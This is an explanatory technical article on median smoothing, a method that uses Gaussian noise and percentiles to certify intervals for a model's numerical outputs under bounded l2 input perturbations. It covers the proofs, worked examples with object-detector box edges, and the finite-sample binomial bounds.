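# Median smoothing for certifying predictions under l2 input perturbations

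## Input perturbations, certificates and smoothing with Gaussian noise

Median smoothing makes the numerical outputs of a machine-learning model provably stable under small changes to the input. The original model, called the base predictor, stays unchanged. A new procedure, called the smoothed predictor, runs the base predictor on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the median of the outputs. For any given input, one can then compute an interval that provably contains this median as long as the input changes by less than a chosen distance. The technique grew out of an older one for classifiers, which return labels instead of numbers, and the ideas are easier to learn from the classifier version.

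### Perturbations and how to measure them

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a cat as "cat". An attacker can work out whether raising or lowering each number would make "cat" less likely, and then change all of them slightly in the harmful direction. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now returns "truck". Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. Making one is not hard. Cullen, Montague and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that attacks typically rely on the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains the model.

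Whether a perturbation is small depends on how one measures it. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry per input dimension. The l2 norm of δ is its ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry, add up the squares, take the square root. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single entry, whatever the others do. An image of three grey pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) is enough to see the difference. Give one attacker an l2 budget of 0.15 and another an l-infinity budget of 0.10:

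| Change to the three pixels | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | Within l2 budget of 0.15? | Within l-infinity budget of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.15, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes | no |
| (+0.08, +0.08, +0.08) | 0.14 | 0.08 | yes | yes |
| (+0.10, −0.10, +0.10) | 0.17 | 0.10 | no | yes |

An l2 bound limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so an attacker can put the whole change into one pixel but must shrink it to change others as well. An l-infinity bound limits each pixel separately, which lets the attacker change all of them by the maximum amount. The two bounds allow sets of perturbations of similar size when the input has three pixels. But when it has 150,528 numbers, changing each by 0.10 gives an l2 norm of almost 39, so an l2 guarantee provides only a weak l-infinity guarantee.

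On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an l2 perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand pixels by 8, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the whole cat photograph, changes each number by about a third of one brightness step. Yet Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) report in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often have an accuracy near zero against attacks with a budget of 0.5.

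A threat model defines what an attacker may do. In median smoothing, the attacker may add any perturbation with an l2 norm of at most ε, the perturbation budget, to the input of a trained model. The attacker may know anything about the model and search for a perturbation for any length of time. Many real attacks fall outside this threat model. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can exceed the budget because it can change many pixels by a large amount, and planting bad examples in the training data does not change the input.

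### Empirical defences and certificates

An empirical defence is one that has survived the attacks people have tried on it. The most successful is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples while the model learns and adds them to the training data. Surviving known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will survive new ones. Cullen and colleagues describe how adversarial training countered single-step attacks, attackers switched to several steps, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke defensive distillation too. Cohen and colleagues observe that, for any particular input, one can usually report only that a specific attack failed to find a harmful perturbation.

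A certificate proves that the output for a given input stays within stated limits under every perturbation in the allowed set, including any that a search might miss. For a classifier, the limit is that the label does not change, and the certified radius is the largest l2 perturbation size for which the proof holds. With most practical methods, a certified label is stable, but a label without a certificate may be stable too.

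One family of certification methods tracks, layer by layer, the values a network could produce. In 2019 these methods did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Smoothing avoids this limitation because it uses only the network's outputs.

### The Gaussian distribution function

Gaussian noise with noise level σ changes each input number by an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The component of this noise along any direction follows the same bell curve, however many dimensions the input has.

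The function Φ gives the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian (mean 0, σ = 1) falls below a given value. Half of all draws fall below zero, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Similarly, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a value, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. It grows without bound as the probability approaches 1.

### A majority vote and its radius

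To smooth a classifier, add Gaussian noise to the input many times, run the base predictor on each noisy copy, and return the label that comes up most often. This is randomized smoothing. Let p be the probability that the base predictor returns the winning label on a random noisy copy. If p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues proved, then no perturbation with an l2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Suppose 90% of noisy copies of the cat photograph come out as "cat" at σ = 0.25. Then R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At 99% the radius would be 0.58, and at 60% only 0.06.

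The proof considers the worst base predictor that returns "cat" on 90% of the noise cloud centred on the original photograph, since nothing else is known about the predictor. When an attacker shifts the centre by δ, this worst predictor returns "cat" on the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud. It must still label 90% of the original cloud "cat", so those labels go to the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original. This relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst predictor therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the near side and something else beyond.

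If 90% of the original cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the original photograph. Moving the photograph towards the boundary lowers the share of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.1 leaves at least 81%, and one of length 0.25 at least 61%. At 0.32 the centre of the cloud is on the boundary, so the share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. Any real base predictor with the same 90% share does at least as well as this one.

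The argument does not depend on the model's architecture or the number of input dimensions, and it bounds both increases and decreases in a probability. A perturbation of length r leaves any label's probability p between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). This two-sided bound appears in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) and carries over to medians. With more than two labels, using the runner-up's probability q as well as the top label's probability p can give a slightly larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Cohen and colleagues also showed that this is the largest radius that can be certified from those two probabilities alone, because for every longer perturbation there is some base predictor with the same probabilities whose vote flips.

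The proof depends only on the component of the noise along δ, so the noise can help even though it is much larger than the perturbation. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise draw on the cat photograph has an l2 norm of about 97, some three hundred times the certified radius, but that length is spread over 150,528 directions.

### What it costs

The formula needs p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. In practice one estimates p from n noisy runs and uses a cautious lower limit on it in the formula. Because the noise draws are random, the certificate has a small probability η of failing. If 9,000 of 10,000 runs return "cat", a lower limit with η = 0.001 reduces the radius from 0.32 to about 0.31. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image at the same η. Even when every run agrees, the lower limit stays just below 1, so 100,000 runs can never certify a radius much larger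 than 4σ.

In those experiments, each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate takes far less computing, since 100 runs are usually enough to determine which answer wins the vote. It took 0.15 seconds, though the procedure gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. At 110 seconds each, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026), which instead uses a trained network to predict the result of the vote.

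The theorem holds for any base predictor, but one trained only on clean images tends to perform poorly on noisy images, and then there is no majority prediction to certify. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared clean and noisy training in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, standard smoothing certified 0.2% of images at radius 0.5 when the base predictor was trained only on clean images, and 45.4% when it was trained on noisy ones.

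The noise level is also a compromise. To reach a radius of 0.5, the winning label needs a probability of 0.977 at σ = 0.25 but only 0.84 at σ = 0.5, though the noisier images are harder to recognise. Larger noise levels therefore suit larger radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each input and prove that the guarantee holds as long as σ is constant throughout the certified region.

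### From 16% to above 70% on ImageNet

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed predictor labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It counts only correct labels because a wrong label can also be stable under perturbations.

Lécuyer and colleagues introduced smoothing as a certified defence in 2019. They called it PixelDP and borrowed its proof from differential privacy, a theory about limiting what a computation reveals about any single record. It was the first certified classifier for ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 16% at an l2 radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at the same radius later that year. Part of the gain came from their formula, which gives a larger radius for the same vote, and part came from a better classifier, which was 67% accurate without any attack, against 33% for PixelDP.

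Most later progress has come from better base predictors, with the theorem unchanged. Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. This gave 71.1% at the same radius without retraining. *DensePure* (2022) added a second vote over several denoised versions of each noisy image and reported 77.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and reported 74%. It certified only 100 images, so the sampling error alone is over four percentage points, and the 74% cannot be confidently ranked against the two earlier results.

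These numbers also depend heavily on which classifier follows the denoiser. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with a smaller classifier. The diffusion method of 2022 dropped to 61% and *DensePure*, with fewer votes than in the original, to 64.6%. *DensePure*'s additional vote was also slow, taking 52 minutes for a single image.

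Smoothing is no longer the only way to certify predictions on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of up to two billion parameters whose output never changes by more than the input does in l2 distance. Their certificates need no noise and have no failure probability. At radius 1.0 they cover 22.4% of images, compared with 37% for smoothing in 2019 and 64% for the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues. For now, accepting a failure probability of one in a thousand allows much higher certified accuracy.

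### Outputs that are numbers

All of this relies on counting votes, but many models return outputs that can't be counted that way. A depth estimator, for example, returns a distance for every pixel in a photograph. Such models are no safer than classifiers. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), an attack that cut classification accuracy from 94.89% to zero also raised the error of depth estimates from 0.55 to 6.4. But on three noisy copies of a photograph, the estimate for one pixel might be 2.31, 2.28 and 2.35 metres. No value occurs twice, so there is no winner and no p to put into the formula. Sorting the distances into bins and voting on the bins would not solve this, because an estimate near the edge of a bin could switch bins after moving by a millimetre and lose its certificate.

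A useful certificate for a numerical output limits how far the number can move, since requiring it to stay exactly the same would be too strict. A one-centimetre shift in a predicted distance is usually harmless, but a five-metre shift is not. This leaves open which summary of the noisy outputs the smoothed predictor should return in place of the winning label, how tight an interval one can prove for it, and, when the output is a list of thousands of numbers, whether the proof covers each number separately or all of them at once.

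## Why medians give tighter bounds than averages

Mean smoothing summarizes many noisy outputs in the simplest way, by averaging them. For a base predictor f, an input x and Gaussian noise G, the smoothed prediction is g(x) = E[f(x + G)], where E is the average over all noise draws. A label's vote share is also an average, because each noisy copy counts as 1 if it receives the label and 0 otherwise. The theory behind majority votes therefore gives a bound for averages too. That bound is weak for outputs such as distances and coordinates, but the lemma behind it is also the main step in the proof for medians.

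### How fast an average can change

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved the lemma in a convenient form. Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let H(x) = E[h(x + G)] be its average under the noise. For every perturbation δ,

|Φ⁻¹(H(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(H(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

So Φ⁻¹(H) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. A function whose rate of change is bounded in this way is called Lipschitz, which gives the Lipschitz lemma its name. Applying Φ recovers the two-sided bound on a label's probability, now for functions that may take fractional values.

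To see why the lemma holds, set σ = 1 and move the input in some direction v of length 1. An identity called Stein's lemma expresses the slope of H in that direction as an average:

slope = E[(v·G) h(x + G)],

where v·G is the component of the noise along v. Noise draws that point forwards count positively and draws that point backwards count negatively. Now compare all functions h with the same average p. The slope is largest when h equals 1 on the draws that point furthest forwards, those with v·G above −Φ⁻¹(p), and 0 on all others. Any other function has some of its value behind this boundary and some room to spare beyond it. Moving value forwards across the boundary keeps the average at p and increases the slope, so no other function can be the maximum.

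For this extreme function, the slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(H) is the product of the two, which is 1 for the extreme function and at most 1 for every other. For noise level σ, rescaling the input space changes this bound from 1 to 1/σ. Course notes titled *Lecture 14* (2019) give the same proof in smaller steps, but misprint the final constant as σ.

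The function that attains the bound is the same as the worst predictor for the majority vote, and its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. Probability theorists call the corresponding fact the shift inequality for Gaussian measure. According to *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (2026), only regions with such a flat boundary reach equality in it.

Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler lemma without Φ⁻¹, in which H itself changes by at most about 0.80/σ per unit of distance. For a perturbation of length 1.44σ, this allows a change of 1.15, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1, so it rules out no values of H. The version with Φ⁻¹ always rules out part of the range.

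### The bound on an average

Suppose the outputs of f always lie between two limits, l and u. Then (f − l)/(u − l) lies between 0 and 1, and the lemma applies to it. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, the paper that introduced median smoothing, write out the result. With p = (g(x) − l)/(u − l), every perturbation of length at most ε leaves the average in the range

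l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph, and one of its outputs is the horizontal position of a box's left edge. If the photograph is 416 pixels wide, this position lies between l = 0 and u = 416. Suppose the positions on noisy copies of the photograph follow a bell curve with mean 208 and standard deviation 5, so nearly all of them fall within 15 pixels of the mean. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the values Chiang and colleagues used in their experiments, ε/σ = 1.44.

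The average is 208, exactly halfway between the limits, so p = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 0. The lower bound is 416 × Φ(−1.44) ≈ 31 and the upper bound is 416 × Φ(1.44) ≈ 385. The certified interval covers most of the photograph, even though the noisy runs agree to within a few pixels. With a much smaller perturbation, ε/σ = 0.25, the interval is still wide, running from 167 to 249.

Averages give looser bounds because the formula uses only the average of the noisy outputs, so the bound must hold for every predictor with the same average. An average of 208, for example, could also come from a predictor that puts the edge at 0 for half of the noisy inputs and at 416 for the other half.

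*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker example, a classifier that reports a confidence of 0.55 on every noisy copy of an image. No perturbation can change its average confidence. But the bound must also allow for a classifier that reports 1 on 55% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, whose average can drop to 0.5 after a perturbation of only 0.13σ.

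Chiang and colleagues also point out that the bound depends on where the average lies between the limits. It is loosest in the middle. If the box edge had an average position of 10 instead of 208, the interval at ε/σ = 1.44 would run from about 0 to 123, roughly a third as wide as the interval for 208. An object in the middle of the picture gets a worse certificate than one at the side, even if the detector is equally stable at both positions.

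Mean smoothing also has trouble with outputs that have no natural limits, because its interval widens with the range from l to u, and the formula gives no useful bound if either limit is infinite. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* when they tried to certify predictions of where pedestrians will walk. To use mean smoothing, they recorded the smallest and largest values the model predicted for each coordinate on the training data, and clipped later predictions to that range. Clipping makes the theorem apply but also changes the predictor, and their version with medians did not need it.

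Averaging can also produce answers that the base predictor would never give, an effect Chiang and colleagues call blurring. If half of the noisy runs place the edge of a box at 100 and the other half at 300, their average is 200, where there may be no object.

### Percentile smoothing

Percentile smoothing returns a chosen percentile of the noisy outputs. Median smoothing returns the 50th percentile, the value with half of the outputs below it and half above. In the formulas, p is the percentile written as a fraction, so the median has p = 0.5.

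Outputs such as labels or whole pixels can have ties and gaps, and then a percentile needs a more careful definition. Let F(y) be the probability that a noisy output is at most y. Chiang and colleagues define two versions of the percentile:

- the sup version, sup{y : F(y) ≤ p}, which is the end of the stretch where F has not yet risen above p;
- the inf version, inf{y : F(y) ≥ p}, which is the first value at which F reaches p.

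The inf and sup versions agree whenever F rises through p without leveling off there. Suppose a model returns 1 on exactly half of the noisy copies and 2 on the other half. F reaches 0.5 at the value 1 and stays there until 2, so the inf version of the median is 1 and the sup version is 2, and either is a reasonable median.

An earlier draft of the paper defined the percentile with a maximum instead of a sup. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, noted in the published reviews that this definition fails for a constant predictor. If f always returns 0, then F(y) ≤ p holds for every negative y but not at 0. The set of negative numbers has no maximum, so the draft's percentile did not exist, whereas the sup gives the correct value of 0.

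### The median lemma

The lemma of Chiang and colleagues locates the median at a perturbed input using percentiles at the clean input. For every perturbation with an l2 norm below ε, the median at x + δ lies between

the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile and the Φ(ε/σ) percentile of f(x + G).

The lower end uses the sup version and the upper end uses the inf version. The bounds hold for both versions of the median. For a general percentile p, the lower and upper ends are the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

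The proof replaces the question of how large a number is with a yes-or-no question, and the Lipschitz lemma applies to that without any limits on f.

1. Fix a threshold t. Define h to be 1 where the output of f is at most t, and 0 where it is above t. This function only takes the values 0 and 1, even if f itself is unbounded.
2. The average of h under the noise is the probability that a noisy output is at most t. At the clean input this is F(t).
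3. Choose t to be the Φ(ε/σ) percentile at the clean input, so that F(t) is at least Φ(ε/σ).
4. By the Lipschitz lemma, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can reduce this probability to no less than Φ(ε/σ − ‖δ‖/σ). Since ‖δ‖ is below ε, the result is above Φ(0) = 0.5.
5. More than half of the noisy outputs at the perturbed input are therefore at most t, so their median is at most t.

The lower end follows in the same way. For any threshold below the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile, at most a fraction Φ(−ε/σ) of the clean outputs lie at or below it. The perturbation can raise that fraction, but not to one half, so the median stays above the threshold.

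In the box edge example, 92.5% of the clean outputs lie below 215.2, because Φ(1.44) = 0.925 and 208 + 1.44 × 5 = 215.2. An attacker with a budget of ε/σ = 1.44 can reduce this share to 50% but no lower. The median therefore cannot exceed 215.2, and by symmetry it cannot fall below 200.8.

The condition that ‖δ‖ be strictly below ε matters when the base predictor's output can jump. For example, suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from the clean input, and the predictor returns 0 on the clean input's side and 1 beyond it. At the clean input, a fraction Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs are 0, so the lemma certifies that the median stays at 0. A perturbation of length exactly ε can centre the noise on the boundary. Half of the noisy outputs are then 1, so the sup version of the median is 1. This cannot happen with a continuous base predictor, for which the bound also holds at exactly ε.

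Only the ratio of ε to σ determines which percentiles form the interval. The last two columns apply the median lemma and the bound on the average to the box edge:

| ε/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile | Certified interval for the median | Certified interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 206.8 to 209.3 | 167 to 249 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 205.5 to 210.5 | 128 to 288 |
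| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 203 to 213 | 66 to 350 |
| 1.44 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 200.8 to 215.2 | 31 to 385 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 198 to 218 | 9 to 407 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 193 to 223 | 0.6 to 415.4 |

At ε/σ = 1.44, the interval is 14 pixels wide for the median and 354 pixels wide for the average. The median's interval would be the same in a photograph ten times as wide if the noisy outputs kept the same spread.

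A larger σ reduces ε/σ and brings the two percentiles closer together, but it does not always narrow the interval, because more noise usually spreads out the outputs. When σ is small enough that ε/σ = 3, only about one output in 740 falls beyond each end of the interval, so the ends are hard to estimate from a limited number of noisy runs.

### No better bound from the same information

The median lemma uses only the distribution of f's noisy outputs at x. No method can prove a narrower interval from that information alone, because some predictor with the same distribution reaches both ends.

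To build this predictor, pick a direction v and let g₁ be the component of the noise along it. Dividing by σ gives a standard Gaussian draw, and applying Φ to that gives a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applying F⁻¹, the function that returns the percentile for a given fraction, then gives an output with the distribution F. So the predictor whose noisy outputs at x are

F⁻¹(Φ(g₁/σ))

has the required distribution, whatever F is. Its output depends on a single direction and never decreases along it.

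Moving the input by ε along v changes the component g₁ to g₁ + ε, which has median ε. Since the predictor never decreases, its median output becomes F⁻¹(Φ(ε/σ)), the upper end of the certified interval. Moving the input by ε in the opposite direction gives the lower end. Where F has jumps, perturbations slightly shorter than ε reach or approach the same ends. A certificate based on F alone must be valid for this predictor, so it must include the whole interval.

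For the box edge, the worst predictor is 208 + 5g₁/σ, which is linear. The certified interval is exact for every linear base predictor. Let f(x) = a·x + b, where a is a list of weights. The noisy outputs follow a bell curve with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ‖a‖, so the percentiles in the lemma are f(x) − ε‖a‖ and f(x) + ε‖a‖, which don't depend on σ. The largest change that a perturbation of length ε can cause in f is also ε‖a‖, when it points along a.

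For the earlier image of three grey pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), a predictor with weights (2, −1, 2) and b = 0 outputs 1.7. The weight vector has l2 length 3, so an l2 budget of 0.15 gives a certified interval from 1.25 to 2.15. The perturbation (0.10, −0.05, 0.10) has length 0.15 and moves the output to 2.15.

A neural network rarely reaches this worst case. To reach the upper end of the interval, the inputs on which its output is at or below that end would have to fill a region with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. For any other shape, the shift inequality is strict, so the bound has some slack. The lemma cannot measure this slack because the distribution of outputs does not show which noise draws produced them.

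### How much of the gain comes from the median itself

For a linear predictor and Gaussian noise, the average and the median both equal f(x), so an input perturbation moves them by the same amount. The average's certificate is worse only because its formula doesn't use the distribution of the outputs.

Kumar and colleagues corrected this for averages. Their bound applies the median lemma's step at many thresholds instead of one. For each threshold, they limit how much a perturbation can change the share of outputs above it, then add up these limits to bound the average. The bound is tight, and its worst-case predictor changes in steps along the direction of the perturbation. If the distribution is known exactly and the steps are very fine, the certified interval for the average box edge shrinks from 31–385 to 201–215, the same as for the median. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement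 Learning* (2021) uses the same construction to bound the average total reward of a software agent under attack.

Most of the difference in the worked example comes from using the whole distribution. The median has another advantage when the distribution has to be estimated, because an average depends on outputs that no run has produced. With 100,000 noisy runs and a failure probability of 0.001, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, about 0.6% of the outputs could lie above anything observed. A perturbation with ε/σ = 1.44 could increase that share to 14%. If all those outputs were at 416, they would raise the average by about 27 pixels, and the certified interval for the average would widen to roughly 173–243. The same uncertainty widens the median's interval by about a quarter of a pixel at each end. The improved bound on the average still needs the limits l and u to restrict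 how far unobserved outputs can move the average.

Sometimes the average really is less stable than the median. Suppose 99% of the noisy outputs are close to 208 and the other 1% are at 416, perhaps because the detector occasionally confuses two objects. The average is 210. A perturbation with ε/σ = 1.44 can raise the share of bad outputs from 1% to 19%, which moves the average to 247. No certificate based only on the output distribution could rule this out, because some predictor with that distribution behaves this way. The median stays close to 208 because 19% is still well below half. *CROP* (2021), which derived both kinds of bound for an agent's total reward, calls the percentile bound "more practical and tighter".

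There is also a middle course, which uses the spread of the outputs but not their full distribution. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, showed that if the noisy outputs have standard deviation s, the average can move by at most

s √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1).

This bound needs no limits on the output. For the box edge it gives 208 ± 13, or about 195–221, which is much tighter than the bound from the average alone but wider than the median's interval. It is wider because its worst case is a predictor that grows exponentially in the direction of the perturbation. Such a predictor can have a standard deviation of 5, but its outputs would have a long tail on one side, so they could not follow the bell curve in the example.

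Zhang and Frank then add the gradient of the smoothed predictor, which measures how steeply the average changes at x. The output distribution does not contain this information, and using it can give a tighter interval than the median's. If the gradient of the average box edge is zero at x, then at ε/σ = 0.25 the average can move by only about 0.2 pixels, compared with 1.25 for the median. The tightness result still holds, because the straight-line predictor that reaches the ends of the median's interval has a steep gradient. Zhang and Frank estimate both the spread and the gradient from noisy runs using a large-sample approximation, so their stated failure probability is not exact for a finite number of runs.

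The median can also have looser bounds than the average. One example is the earlier detector that places an edge at 100 on half of the noisy copies and at 300 on the other half. An arbitrarily small perturbation can shift the majority from one value to the other, so the certified interval for the median runs from 100 to 300 however small ε is. The average changes gradually, and at ε/σ = 0.25 even the crude bound with l = 0 and u = 416 keeps it between 159 and 241. The median gives tight bounds only when the noisy outputs are concentrated around their middle, with no large gap there.

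## Computing the bounds from a finite number of noisy runs

The median lemma gives a certified interval whose ends are two percentiles of the noisy outputs. Like a label's probability, these percentiles can only be estimated from n noisy runs. To do this, one sorts the n outputs and picks two of them as the ends of the interval, far enough out that the interval encloses the true percentiles almost every time.

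### Counting outputs below a percentile

With ten noisy outputs, the ninth smallest can serve as an upper bound on the true median. It falls below the true median only if at least nine of the ten outputs do. Each output has a one-half chance of being below the median, so this happens with probability 11/1024, or 1.1%. The ninth smallest is therefore an upper bound with probability 98.9%, whatever the distribution of the outputs.

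The same count works for any percentile. Let t be the upper end of the exact interval, which is the percentile p = Φ(ε/σ). Each noisy output falls below t with probability p, or less if the distribution has a jump at t. The number of outputs below t then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n flips of a biased coin. The q-th smallest output is below t exactly when at least q outputs are. So the q-th smallest is at or above t with probability at least

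P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ q − 1) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n outputs.

Chiang and colleagues mistakenly print this sum with limits from i = 1 to q. They split the event according to which two neighbouring outputs t falls between. If t lies between the (i−1)-th and i-th outputs, then i − 1 outputs are below it, but their formula uses the probability that i are. With 2,000 runs and moderate ε/σ, the error moves the bound by only one output. It matters more when q = n, because the printed sum is then almost exactly 1, which implies that the largest output is almost always a valid upper bound. The largest output fails whenever all n outputs fall below t, which has probability pⁿ, or 6.7% for ε/σ = 3 and n = 2,000.

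### The procedure

1. Choose σ, ε, n and the failure probability η for each bound. Compute the two percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).
2. Find the smallest q for which P(Binomial(n, Φ(ε/σ)) ≤ q − 1) is at least 1 − η. Call it q_u. By symmetry, the position for the lower bound is q_l = n + 1 − q_u. If no q up to n is large enough, the interval has no finite ends.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to n copies of the input and run the base predictor on each.
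4. Sort the n outputs. If the predictor returns several numbers, sort each coordinate separately.
5. Return the middle output as the prediction, and the q_l-th and q_u-th smallest as the ends of the certified interval.

The positions q_l and q_u do not depend on the model or the input, so they can be calculated once for a whole data set. The same sorted outputs can be used to find intervals for other values of ε. Each bound fails with probability at most η, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2η. The probability that at least one bound fails can increase with the number of output coordinates.

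Certifying a classifier requires extra runs to choose a label before estimating that label's probability. The ImageNet experiments in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* used 50 of 2,000 runs to choose the label and the other 1,950 to certify it. Median smoothing doesn't require choosing a label, so the same runs provide both the prediction and the interval.

### An example with 2,000 runs

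For the earlier setting of σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 runs and a confidence of 99.999% for each bound, so η = 0.00001. On average, 150 of the 2,000 outputs lie beyond each end of the exact interval.

The 150th largest output would be a poor upper bound because it falls below the 92.5th percentile about half the time. The number of outputs above that percentile has a standard deviation of about 12, and 99.999% confidence requires a margin of roughly four standard deviations. The binomial formula gives q_u = 1,899, which is the 102nd largest output, and q_l = 102. The failure probability at each end is 0.0000074. Using the 103rd largest output instead would raise it to 0.0000113, above the limit of 0.00001.

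With a finite sample, the bounds use roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 7.5th and 92.5th. In the box edge example, this typically widens the interval from 200.8–215.2 to about 199.8–216.2, one pixel at each end. If the outputs had long tails, moving from the 92.5th to the 95th percentile could widen the interval much more.

### The sample size limits the perturbation budget

The most cautious upper bound available is the largest output, which fails with probability pⁿ. If pⁿ is greater than η, no output is safe enough. A finite upper bound therefore exists only if Φ(ε/σ)ⁿ ≤ η, or equivalently

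ε/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(η^(1/n)).

For n = 2,000 and η = 0.00001, the perturbation budget can be at most 2.53σ. At σ = 0.25, the noisy runs therefore give no upper or lower bound for budgets above 0.63, even if all 2,000 outputs are identical. Any natural limits on the output still apply, such as the borders of the photograph for a box edge.

The table shows how the interval and the limit change with n, at η = 0.00001. The middle columns are for the box edge at ε/σ = 1.44.

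| Noisy runs n | Position of each end, counted from the outside, as a share of n | Typical interval | Largest ε/σ with a finite interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no finite interval | no finite interval | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 199.4 to 216.6 | 2.28 |
| 2,000 | 5.1% | 199.8 to 216.2 | 2.53 |
| 10,000 | 6.4% | 200.4 to 215.6 | 3.05 |
| 100,000 | 7.1% | 200.7 to 215.3 | 3.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4% | 200.8 to 215.2 | 4.23 |

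The computed bounds approach the exact percentiles quickly as the number of runs grows. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) plots the same narrowing gap. It uses median smoothing, with 1,000 runs, to protect a network that chooses the noise level for a classifier.

The limit on ε/σ rises much more slowly than the number of runs, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. A ratio of 3 needs about 8,500 runs, a ratio of 4 about 364,000 and a ratio of 5 about 40 million. Accepting a larger failure probability η helps little. With 2,000 runs, raising η from 0.00001 to 0.001 raises the limit only from 2.53 to 2.70. For a larger perturbation budget ε, increasing σ usually takes less computation than adding runs, but it makes the inputs noisier.

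Classifiers have the same limit, and Voráček (2024) uses it to explain why plots of certified accuracy drop sharply at the largest radii in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. To remedy this, Voráček randomises the confidence bound so that its failure probability is exactly η. The same method works for sorted outputs but improves the bounds very little. In the example with 2,000 runs, one could use the 103rd largest output about two thirds of the time and the 102nd otherwise. Beyond the limit, the randomised bound would rarely be finite, only about once in 6,700 attempts for ε/σ = 3.

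### The prediction is itself a sample median

The certificate covers the true median over all possible noise draws, but a deployed system returns the median of n outputs, which varies a little from one set of draws to the next. In the box edge example, the sample median has a standard deviation of 0.14 pixels with 2,000 runs and 0.63 pixels with 100. If an attack moves the true median to the end of the certified interval, the sample median could land just outside it.

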